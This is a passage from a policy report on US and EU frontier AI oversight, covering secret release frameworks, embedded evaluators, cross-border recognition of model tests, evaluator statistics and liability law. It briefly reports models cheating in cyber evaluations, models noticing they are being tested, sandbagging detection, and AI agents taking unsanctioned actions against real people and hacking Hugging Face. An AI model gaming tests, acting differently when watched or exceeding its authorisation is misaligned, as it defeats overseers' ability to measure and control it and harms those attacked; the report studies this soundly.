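Critics on the left and the right call this licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think-tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank on the right, takes much the same view. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating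 access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Commerce imposed licensing on Anthropic, at least for foreign users. It is fair to infer from the timing that OpenAI in effect faced the same, but the company agreed to the request and nobody has published a legal threat. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a compulsory scheme would need an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block it otherwise. Commerce did use an existing power in June, but that power was designed to control exports and gives little guidance on when a model is safe enough to sell in the US.

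### A framework that nobody outside may read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft while American allies were still waiting to see the rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the framework, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also secret.

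Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found in September that participating companies still had questions about how to approach the government, who would review the models and which models the framework covered. The framework also has no public standard for reporting incidents, whereas the EU requires providers of the most powerful models to report them.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes what it sees as abuse of executive power, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, participants and legal basis. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) sets out its case. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its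 AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a little-known website that links to the government's letter, lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

The government has a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark, since publishing it would show developers and attackers what the NSA looks for. It has a much weaker case for hiding who may take part, how long a review lasts and what happens afterwards. The Europeans would need at least those facts to judge the system. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the secrecy also leaves it unclear whether companies may share models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources give one critic's view, but this question is factual and the White House could answer it in a sentence.

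### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Private evaluators may end up knowing more about these models than either government. Until recently, most worked without access to developers' private information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers who did give access usually did so under one-off contracts that the public rarely saw. The developer could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

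Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for third-party audits. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the whole company. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators that would gain from more auditing, though developers could easily rebut their account of the contracts by publishing them.

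In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let evaluators work inside the companies. "An update on independent evaluators" (Anthropic, October 2026) and "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (OpenAI, November 2026) describe different terms for this work.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
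| What they may see | Much of what an employee sees; other evaluators get less | What each agreed scope allows |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, without a company veto | Their own findings |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's position is stronger at Anthropic, which can only redact the report, than at the other company, which can also ask for a delay. But the evaluators at both companies are there by invitation. The published terms give regulators in Washington and Brussels no right to the unredacted report, and that right is what made the drug inspection agreement work. A redaction may also remove the evidence a foreign regulator would need to test the conclusion.

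The AI Office plans a workshop on these arrangements for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long embedded evaluators should stay, whether they need access to training data and internal incident records, and how they should settle disputes about scope. It also asks on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report, whether the report should state that a redaction affects its conclusions, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators. The AI Office also raises cooling-off periods and rotation, because an evaluator who works beside a company's staff for a year may become reluctant to criticise them.

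The same evaluators work for companies that sell in both the US and the EU, so the terms that the AI Office comes to expect may also shape reports that Americans read. It is harder to say whether one regulator could rely on a report written for another.

### Would an American test count in Europe?

No EU text appears to give special weight to an evaluation by a foreign public institute. Article 39, which lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems under an agreement, does not cover general-purpose models, and the rules on those models contain no equivalent provision.

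A company could still include a CAISI report in the evidence it sends to the AI Office, or ask CAISI to be its external evaluator under the Code. CAISI is outside the companies' control, and the AI Office's published summary of its criteria does not mention an evaluator's nationality. A thorough American report might persuade the AI Office that it has enough information without evaluating the model itself. In each case the AI Office would be accepting one result on its merits, without committing to accept later ones.

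The proposed criteria protect against influence by the developer but do not seem to address influence by a government that wants its own companies to sell abroad. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American exports, so the EU could reasonably ask about such influence before relying on CAISI regularly. The AI Office would also be unable to examine the methods or results of the classified NSA tests.

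No US federal law requires an evaluation of a frontier model, so there is no federal requirement that a European evaluation could satisfy. A US agency could read a European evaluation and decide to do less testing, but the company would benefit little from a formal promise to do so.

### Could a federal promise bind the states?

The binding duties on American frontier developers come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from January 2027.

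| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far third parties took part | No compulsory outside test |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

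These laws rely on disclosure and do not require a government test. Axios found that they don't cover what happened in the Hugging Face case. California's law includes a limited form of recognition. The state's emergency services office may accept federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as its own, and a company can then comply by following those rules. The clause does not extend to foreign rules such as the EU's.

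A federal promise to the EU might or might not override such state laws, depending on its form. Under the US Constitution, a treaty approved by a two-thirds vote of the Senate, or an agreement Congress has enacted in a statute, prevails over conflicting state law. The courts have sometimes let agreements made by the president alone override state law too. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that the president could not order Texas to obey an international court's judgment when neither the treaty nor Congress had made the judgment binding in US law.

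A memorandum between CAISI and the AI Office would almost certainly not bind California. An agreement signed by the president might, if it conflicted directly with a state law, but a company would take a risk by relying on that. A federal promise to accept European evaluations would not conflict with these state laws, so a developer could use one test on both sides and still publish its Californian report. State laws would become a serious problem if the US promised that a company approved in Europe would face no further American requirements, or if the states began to require their own tests.

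The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so the EU does not have this difficulty with its member states.

Congress could remove the American uncertainty by pre-empting state law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed putting the main provisions of the Californian and New York laws, and of an Illinois bill, into federal law and barring the states from making their own. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal would also strengthen CAISI and make it the government's main evaluator. A single federal rule would suit OpenAI commercially, but it would also give the EU a single US counterpart with legal authority, which it now lacks.

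### The politics on both sides

The Trump administration opposes international rules on AI. In February 2025 the US declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President Vance criticised European regulation. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. This position still allows technical work between two governments, and the US has continued to take part in some. But the administration could easily present a promise to accept the AI Office's findings as submission to European regulation, especially while it is pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules.

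European politicians face the opposite pressure. According to Uuk, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen has argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to recur. Signatories of the open letter want the EU to support an international board that Canada has proposed. Relying on American tests would be hard to defend at home while the American framework is secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, describes the June directive as part of a shift in decisions about access from open politics to national security. If that shift continues, Europeans will have more reason to build their own testing capacity.

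Voters' concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms, and the new Congress meets in January. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI governance, though this would take time. The Democrats will control committees that can hold hearings and demand the framework's text. The Center for American Progress wants them to also pass a law with clear requirements for frontier models, public disclosure and court review of any restriction. Its article mentions two early bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

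Passing such a law is much harder than holding a hearing, because President Trump can veto it and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A treaty with the EU would need two-thirds of the Senate, and so would need Republican votes as well. Congress could still require CAISI and the NSA, as a condition of their funding, to publish the unclassified parts of their methods for testing models. The AI Office could then compare those methods with its own criteria before either government had to promise anything.

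## Whether one evaluator's results can be relied on by another

Even if CAISI shared its methods with the AI Office and the AI Office approved them, the two would still need to know whether they get the same results when they test the same model. Radio laboratories can check this by measuring the same phone. Governments have tested AI models together since 2024, but they have published very little that compares one evaluator's results with another's.

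### Three joint exercises

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the US and the EU both belong to it.

The US, the UK, Singapore and Japan led the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first joint test, on a Llama 3 model, according to South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. According to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, they tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. They also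 ran over 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which the same nine members ran. Singapore led a test of whether AI agents commit fraud or leak private data, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it behaved safely, for example by refusing a harmful request or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. One model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone and the other institutes graded the results, so the figures can't show whether two institutes working separately would have agreed. Even the shared results do not always match. The Canadian chapter gives the first model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French chapter gives it as 60%.

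The UK led the other half, on hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of puzzles, an easier one with 79 tasks and a harder one with 40 professional-level tasks. The harder set used software that CAISI had written. Each institute ran a baseline to check that the setups matched, and then they divided up the tests of different instructions, tools, randomness and computing allowances. Most of these changes had little effect on the scores. The choice of puzzles had the largest effect, with the better model solving about 68% of the easier set and 11% of the harder one. Seah and colleagues report the results by model and setting, not by institute, so readers cannot tell how far apart the three baselines were.

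The US is not among the listed participants in the second or third exercise, so neither can show whether CAISI and the AI Office would agree.

### Joint British and American tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart have both tested at least three of the same models. An index of AISI's work lists an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026.

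UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models on two tests. The first, described in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. The second test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

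A joint test gives both governments the same facts. But it produces only one set of results, so it can't show how much the two institutes' findings would have differed if each had worked alone.

The nearest thing to a separate check comes from two evaluators, AISI and Irregular, which gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different tasks. In AISI's hardest simulated network, the model succeeded in every run it completed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk, gives success rates of 63% on its easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones, 39% on the hard ones and zero on the elite ones. Both evaluators found GPT-6 Astra far ahead of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but their scores give very different impressions of how strong it is, which is what a legal limit depends on.

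### An invented example

Suppose a law puts extra duties on any model that can complete at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. An American evaluator gives a model 50 such tasks and it completes 20. A European evaluator gives the same model 50 tasks and it completes 30.

Each score estimates the model's true success rate. The usual 95% interval for a score of *p* on *n* tasks is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 20 successes in 50 tasks, that is 0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or 0.4 ± 0.136.

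| | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| American evaluator | 20 of 50 (40%) | 26.4% to 53.6% |
| European evaluator | 30 of 50 (60%) | 46.4% to 73.6% |
| Both together | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40.2% to 59.8% |

Both evaluators' intervals include the 50% limit, so neither has shown whether the model is above or below it. Combining the results does not settle the question, because the combined score is exactly 50%. Combining them would also be wrong unless both evaluators had worked in the same way.

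The outcome then depends on whether the developer or the regulator has the burden of proof. Even the American result is not enough for the developer to prove that its model is below the limit, and even the European result is not enough for the regulator to prove that it is above. Two governments that assign the burden differently could therefore accept each other's figures completely and still reach opposite decisions.

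More tasks would help, but the number needed rises quickly as the true rate approaches the limit. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate was below 50%, an evaluator would need about 190 tasks if the true rate were 40%, and about 780 if it were 45%. Repeating the same 50 tasks would help less, because it gives a more precise measure of how the model does on those tasks but little information about how it does on others. In the third joint exercise, the uncertainty shrank little after five attempts per task.

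### Differences in method

If both evaluators were measuring the same thing, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between scores of 20 and 30 only about one time in twenty. A regulator who saw those two scores should therefore also look for differences in how the evaluators worked.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance for outside evaluators, poor elicitation can make a model look much weaker than it is. Two evaluators could agree to use identical instructions, but wording that suits one model may hold another back. The guidance recommends that grading be identical every time, and that the purpose of the test determine how far the instructions should be.

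An evaluator who adjusts the instructions using the same tasks that produce the final score will tend to overstate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustments and the rest for the final score. In the invented example, that would leave 10 to 15 tasks for scoring, and the margin of error would grow to between 25 and 31 points.

Two evaluators can report different scores for the same model if they count attempts differently. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries. An evaluator who reports the average will write 30%, while one who allows five tries and counts any success will write 83% (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Models often solve a task on some attempts but not on others. In the third joint exercise, this happened on 49% of the easier puzzles for one model and 57% for the other.

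Doubling the computing allowance made almost no difference to those two models, but AISI showed in 2026 that higher limits change how capable newer agents appear. Even a single institute does not always test models under the same conditions. When AISI compared models on The Last Ones, some had ten runs with the full allowance and others had only five.

Randomness settings also affect some models' scores. In the joint exercise, raising the randomness setting from the lowest to the highest value tested cut one model's average score by about 39% but hardly changed the other's.

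**Safeguards and hosting.** If the European evaluator tested the model with its safeguards off, and the American had only an ordinary customer's access, ten refusals could explain the gap between 30 and 20. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The same model's abilities can also differ materially between hosting companies, for example if one stores its parameters less precisely to save money. NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch this.

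Many evaluators use another AI model as a grader. In the third exercise, one grading model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The grading models were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders failed it because it had partly complied, while some of the grading models passed it.

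People also disagreed about what behaviour is acceptable. If one institute allows an agent to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name and another does not, they will give the same behaviour different marks. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) attribute such inconsistencies to differing opinions about a task and its context, so better grading software will not remove them. Evaluators have to agree on how to judge difficult cases before the test.

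**Faults and cheating.** In the third exercise, one puzzle's instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Mistakes can also raise a score, for instance if a model finds the answers in the test environment. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An evaluator that didn't look for cheating would report higher scores for the same model.

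Developers often change a model after a test, so the results may not apply to later versions. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A later version completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The improvement may be real, but two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much by chance more than a third of the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one no longer holds.

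Two evaluators can agree and both be wrong about how a model behaves in ordinary use, because a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In the English part of the third joint exercise, one model seemed aware that it was in a simulation in at least two of its 156 tasks, and the other in at least five. The true numbers may be higher, because a model can suspect this without expressing it. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any such suspicion a model expresses and discuss how it might have affected the result.

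### Twelve out of twelve

A result can be statistically clear and still be easy to misread. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and a design that had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes out of twelve give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100%, so luck does not plausibly explain the result. It is less clear what the model succeeded at, for three reasons.

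First, a setup error gave the model extra access at the start of the test, according to AISI's own post. A real attacker would have to obtain that access first, and the 12 successes do not show that the model could have done so. AISI could find out by correcting the error and repeating the runs. The error matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, if Sol had the same extra access.

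Second, there was no security team that might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. AISI has said that its ranges in general also lack defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts, so a clumsy attack can score as well as a stealthy one. Zero Energy therefore tested whether the model could find a way in, but gave little evidence of whether it could avoid being caught. The result is still useful to companies with weak monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

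Third, AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The result is a fair guide to what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model, but a much weaker one to what an ordinary customer could do.

Evaluators can report different success rates for the same runs, depending on how they count interrupted ones. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Its success rate is 100% if the stopped run is left out and 92% if it is counted as a failure. AISI was right to leave it out, since the model had not failed, but another evaluator might count such a run as a failure without saying so.

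Because AISI disclosed these conditions, a European or American regulator could accept the result for some purposes, such as deciding whether a model can do original security research, and reject it for others. A regulator who received only the score could not make that distinction.

### What testing laboratories do

Ordinary laboratories have the same basic problem and deal with it in three ways. They check their instruments with reference samples, such as metal of known composition. They take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares the answers. Accreditors check their staff, equipment and procedures. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to estimate the uncertainty of their measurements and, where they can, to compare their results with other laboratories' results.

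The natural reference sample for AI is a stored copy of a model with downloadable weights, because it does not change. Two institutes could load the same file and run the same tasks. As an equivalent to a metal sample of known composition, a developer could train a model with a particular hidden ability and see which evaluators find it. AISI has already done something similar in an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms.

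Proficiency tests usually score each laboratory by how far its answer is from the agreed value, divided by the spread the organiser considers normal. A score under 2 is satisfactory and a score of 3 or more calls for action. If the agreed value in the invented example were 50%, chance alone would give a spread of about 7 points with 50 tasks. The two evaluators were each 10 points away, so with that spread both would score about 1.4 and pass. A proficiency test of that size would catch only large errors, and a useful one would need several hundred tasks.

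No such scheme for AI evaluators seems to exist yet. The joint exercises come closest, but they were meant to develop methods together, not to check whether any institute's results were wrong.

Evaluators with different tasks could also compare results through the models they have both tested. CAISI already uses a method based on item response theory, a technique from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model 400 points above one with a 50% chance has about a 91% chance. If CAISI and the AI Office each tested the same few stored models, they could put their separate task sets on one scale without exchanging the tasks. This would work only if both sets measured the same ability. It would also need plenty of data. Kimi K3's position on CAISI's scale was especially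 uncertain because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

Accreditation would come last, because an accreditor needs an agreed method to check against. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different levels and specialities, plus a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The AI Office's planned scores for evaluators' qualifications and independence would cover part of this. Proficiency tests matter because neither measure would show that two qualified evaluators get the same result. An accreditor should also check that an evaluator can contain the AI systems it tests. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security.

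### What evaluators report

The US and the EU already agree on much of what an evaluation report should contain. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, released by NIST in early 2026, lists the network's agreed practices and open questions. The fuller guidance, which followed in July, builds on a NIST draft and cites the EU Code of Practice's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible.

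The Kimi K3 assessment came out the same month as the guidance, so it gives some idea of current practice.

| What the guidance asks evaluators to record | What the Kimi K3 assessment contains |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | The model and its release date; the hosting setup limited which tests the institutes ran, with no details |
| Safeguards | Off for the American models; Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it |
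| Tasks and attempts | 41 tasks on browser flaws; ten attempts on the simulated network |
| Computing allowance | 100 million tokens (units of text) on the network |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals on the main charts |
| Instructions and settings | Not described |
| Full logs of the tests and the grading | Not included |

The assessment was short and preliminary, so it understandably leaves some things out. Another evaluator could learn from it roughly how strong Kimi K3 was but could not repeat the work. Logs matter most for that. With the full logs, the AI Office could regrade an American test by its own rules, much as the FDA draws its own conclusions from a European inspector's report.

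The guidance mainly covers tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of how models tend to behave, and of how much they help people carry out a task, and it refers evaluators to other sources for much of the advice on AI agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a focus for the network's next guidance. For now, the agreed practices are most complete for simple question-and-answer tests and least complete for tests like Zero Energy, which matter more to regulators of frontier models.

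### Findings too dangerous to publish

Reporting an evaluation in full can be unsafe when the test itself is sensitive. A set of questions about making a pathogen, or a log of a working attack, could help people who want to do harm. Publishing the questions also makes them less reliable as a test, because a later model may have seen them in training and would then score too well. In an essay that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous data and the details of successful attacks on safeguards.

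That is a sensible rule for the public, but a foreign regulator that can't see the questions can't judge whether they were too easy or whether the grader marked the answers correctly. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Congress had to change the law before the FDA could share full inspection reports in this way, and logs of a cyberattack would need at least as much protection as drug makers' trade secrets.

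Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can take AISI's setup error into account because AISI chose to publish it. If the same error occurred in a classified test, the AI Office would receive the finding but have no way to discover it was faulty. The office could ask for the test to be repeated on a stored model in front of its own staff, or treat the finding as a warning and run its own test before acting.

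## Who pays when a certified system causes harm

If a faulty test lets a dangerous system onto the market and someone is injured, a court will have to decide who compensates them. In both the EU and the US, a certificate can help the maker defend itself but seldom ends the case. The exceptions matter for mutual recognition because, in those cases, whether a victim receives any compensation could depend on a foreign tester's judgement.

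### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It counts software as a product, including AI and software that customers use online, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products that go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026.

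The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. The directive also would not help a job applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects.

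The victim has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product breaks a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In very technical cases the victim may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

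A violation of the AI Act's safety rules would strengthen the victim's case, but a manufacturer that followed them could still be liable. A court treats compliance as one factor among several. Compliance is a full defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect, which should be rare under the AI Act because its requirements are so general. A manufacturer also stays responsible for defects in software it still controls, including those caused by a missing safety update. A certificate issued at launch is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a version that harms someone two years later.

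Manufacturers can't reduce what they owe victims by arguing that a notified body should have caught the fault. Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, apart from a few exceptions, so none could shield certified companies from these claims.

Each member state still has to write the directive into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes the law, an injured Austrian can't rely directly on the directive against a private company.

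### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the AI's harmful output. This could have helped the rejected job applicant, whose loss falls outside product liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

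In October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. That answer is incomplete, because the Act lets authorities fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation.

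The Greens' Kim van Sparrentak wanted the new law to cover testing and development too. The Product Liability Directive protects only people, not companies. It also doesn't hold a manufacturer liable for a product it never put on sale or into use, so Hugging Face would have had no claim under the directive against OpenAI over the hack by OpenAI's agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discuss a further gap, which is how to divide responsibility among the several companies behind one AI system.

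### American tort law and two device cases

In the US, injury claims mostly come under state law. A victim can sue for negligence, or for a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. A jury usually decides, and it may add punitive damages for very bad conduct. Lawyers often work for a share of the award, and they can demand the other side's documents before trial. In most states, the jury may consider that a product met safety rules but still find it defective, which is close to the European position.

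The main exception is pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. A 1976 law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. The Supreme Court has applied it differently to the FDA's two main routes to market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device through a 510(k) notification, which took about 20 hours to review on average, compared with 1,200 hours for a full approval. Clearance had established that the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device, not that it was safe, so the Court let her claims against the manufacturer go ahead.

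*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had fully approved the catheter, and the company could not change its design without the agency's permission. The US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a damages award would be an extra state requirement, so federal law barred the claims. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's rules.

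Most AI medical devices go through 510(k), so *Riegel* gives their makers little protection from liability. CAISI's voluntary tests almost certainly give none, because they impose no federal requirement.

The 1998 device annex avoided this problem, perhaps by accident. Its product reviews initially excluded the highest-risk devices, so they mainly covered 510(k) clearances, not full approvals. A European body's report could have helped a device reach American patients without taking away their right to sue. If the annex had covered full approvals, a private company in Germany would have helped decide whether patients in Ohio could sue, although the FDA would still have made the final decision on approval.

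### Legal protection for audited developers

Some Americans want to offer AI developers a similar bargain. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted state bills under which companies volunteer for checks by an independent verification organisation. In return, the companies would get some protection from liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). California considered three versions.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the certificate or audit in court | What an injured person would face |
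|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Would lose against a certified developer even if it had been careless |
| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Would have to overcome the presumption |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | Evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim | The court weighs the audit with everything else |

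The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's first version, objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves victims to bear the loss. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself. Business groups and trial lawyers both opposed the bill. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the weaker presumption that followed.

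The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), changes little for the courts. It takes effect on 1 January, and the state has until 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier. Audits remain voluntary. Where practicable, the state must let verifiers reuse audits done for "substantially similar requirements". The law does not limit this to American audits, so a report written to satisfy EU rules might qualify.

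Ohio is considering a legal presumption that verified developers took reasonable care. A supporter compared the scheme to UL's product testing, according to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. The presumption may help developers less than it seems to, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, but it could sway a jury. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification (Fathom (2026)), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot.

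Congress has many proposals but no law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Several proposals would make it easier to sue:

- The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim against developers, including for defective design and failure to warn (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).
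- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue over harm from AI agents (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Other proposals would override state law. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In exchange, large developers would have to accept third-party audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes talks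 on a bill that would combine pre-emption with a duty of care and a federal power to stop a model's release.

A pre-emption clause that bars state "requirements" for AI could also end ordinary injury claims, because in *Riegel* the Court treated damages awards as state requirements. Congress can prevent this with a savings clause, which preserves chosen parts of state law. The draft Trump America AI Act has a general savings clause, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Democrats plan their own bills on testing and liability for the new Congress (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

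### Suing the certifier

The Product Liability Directive lists the businesses that must pay, and certifiers are not among them. A victim can still sue a certifier under national law, usually by proving it was careless. The leading cases come from France's breast implant scandal.

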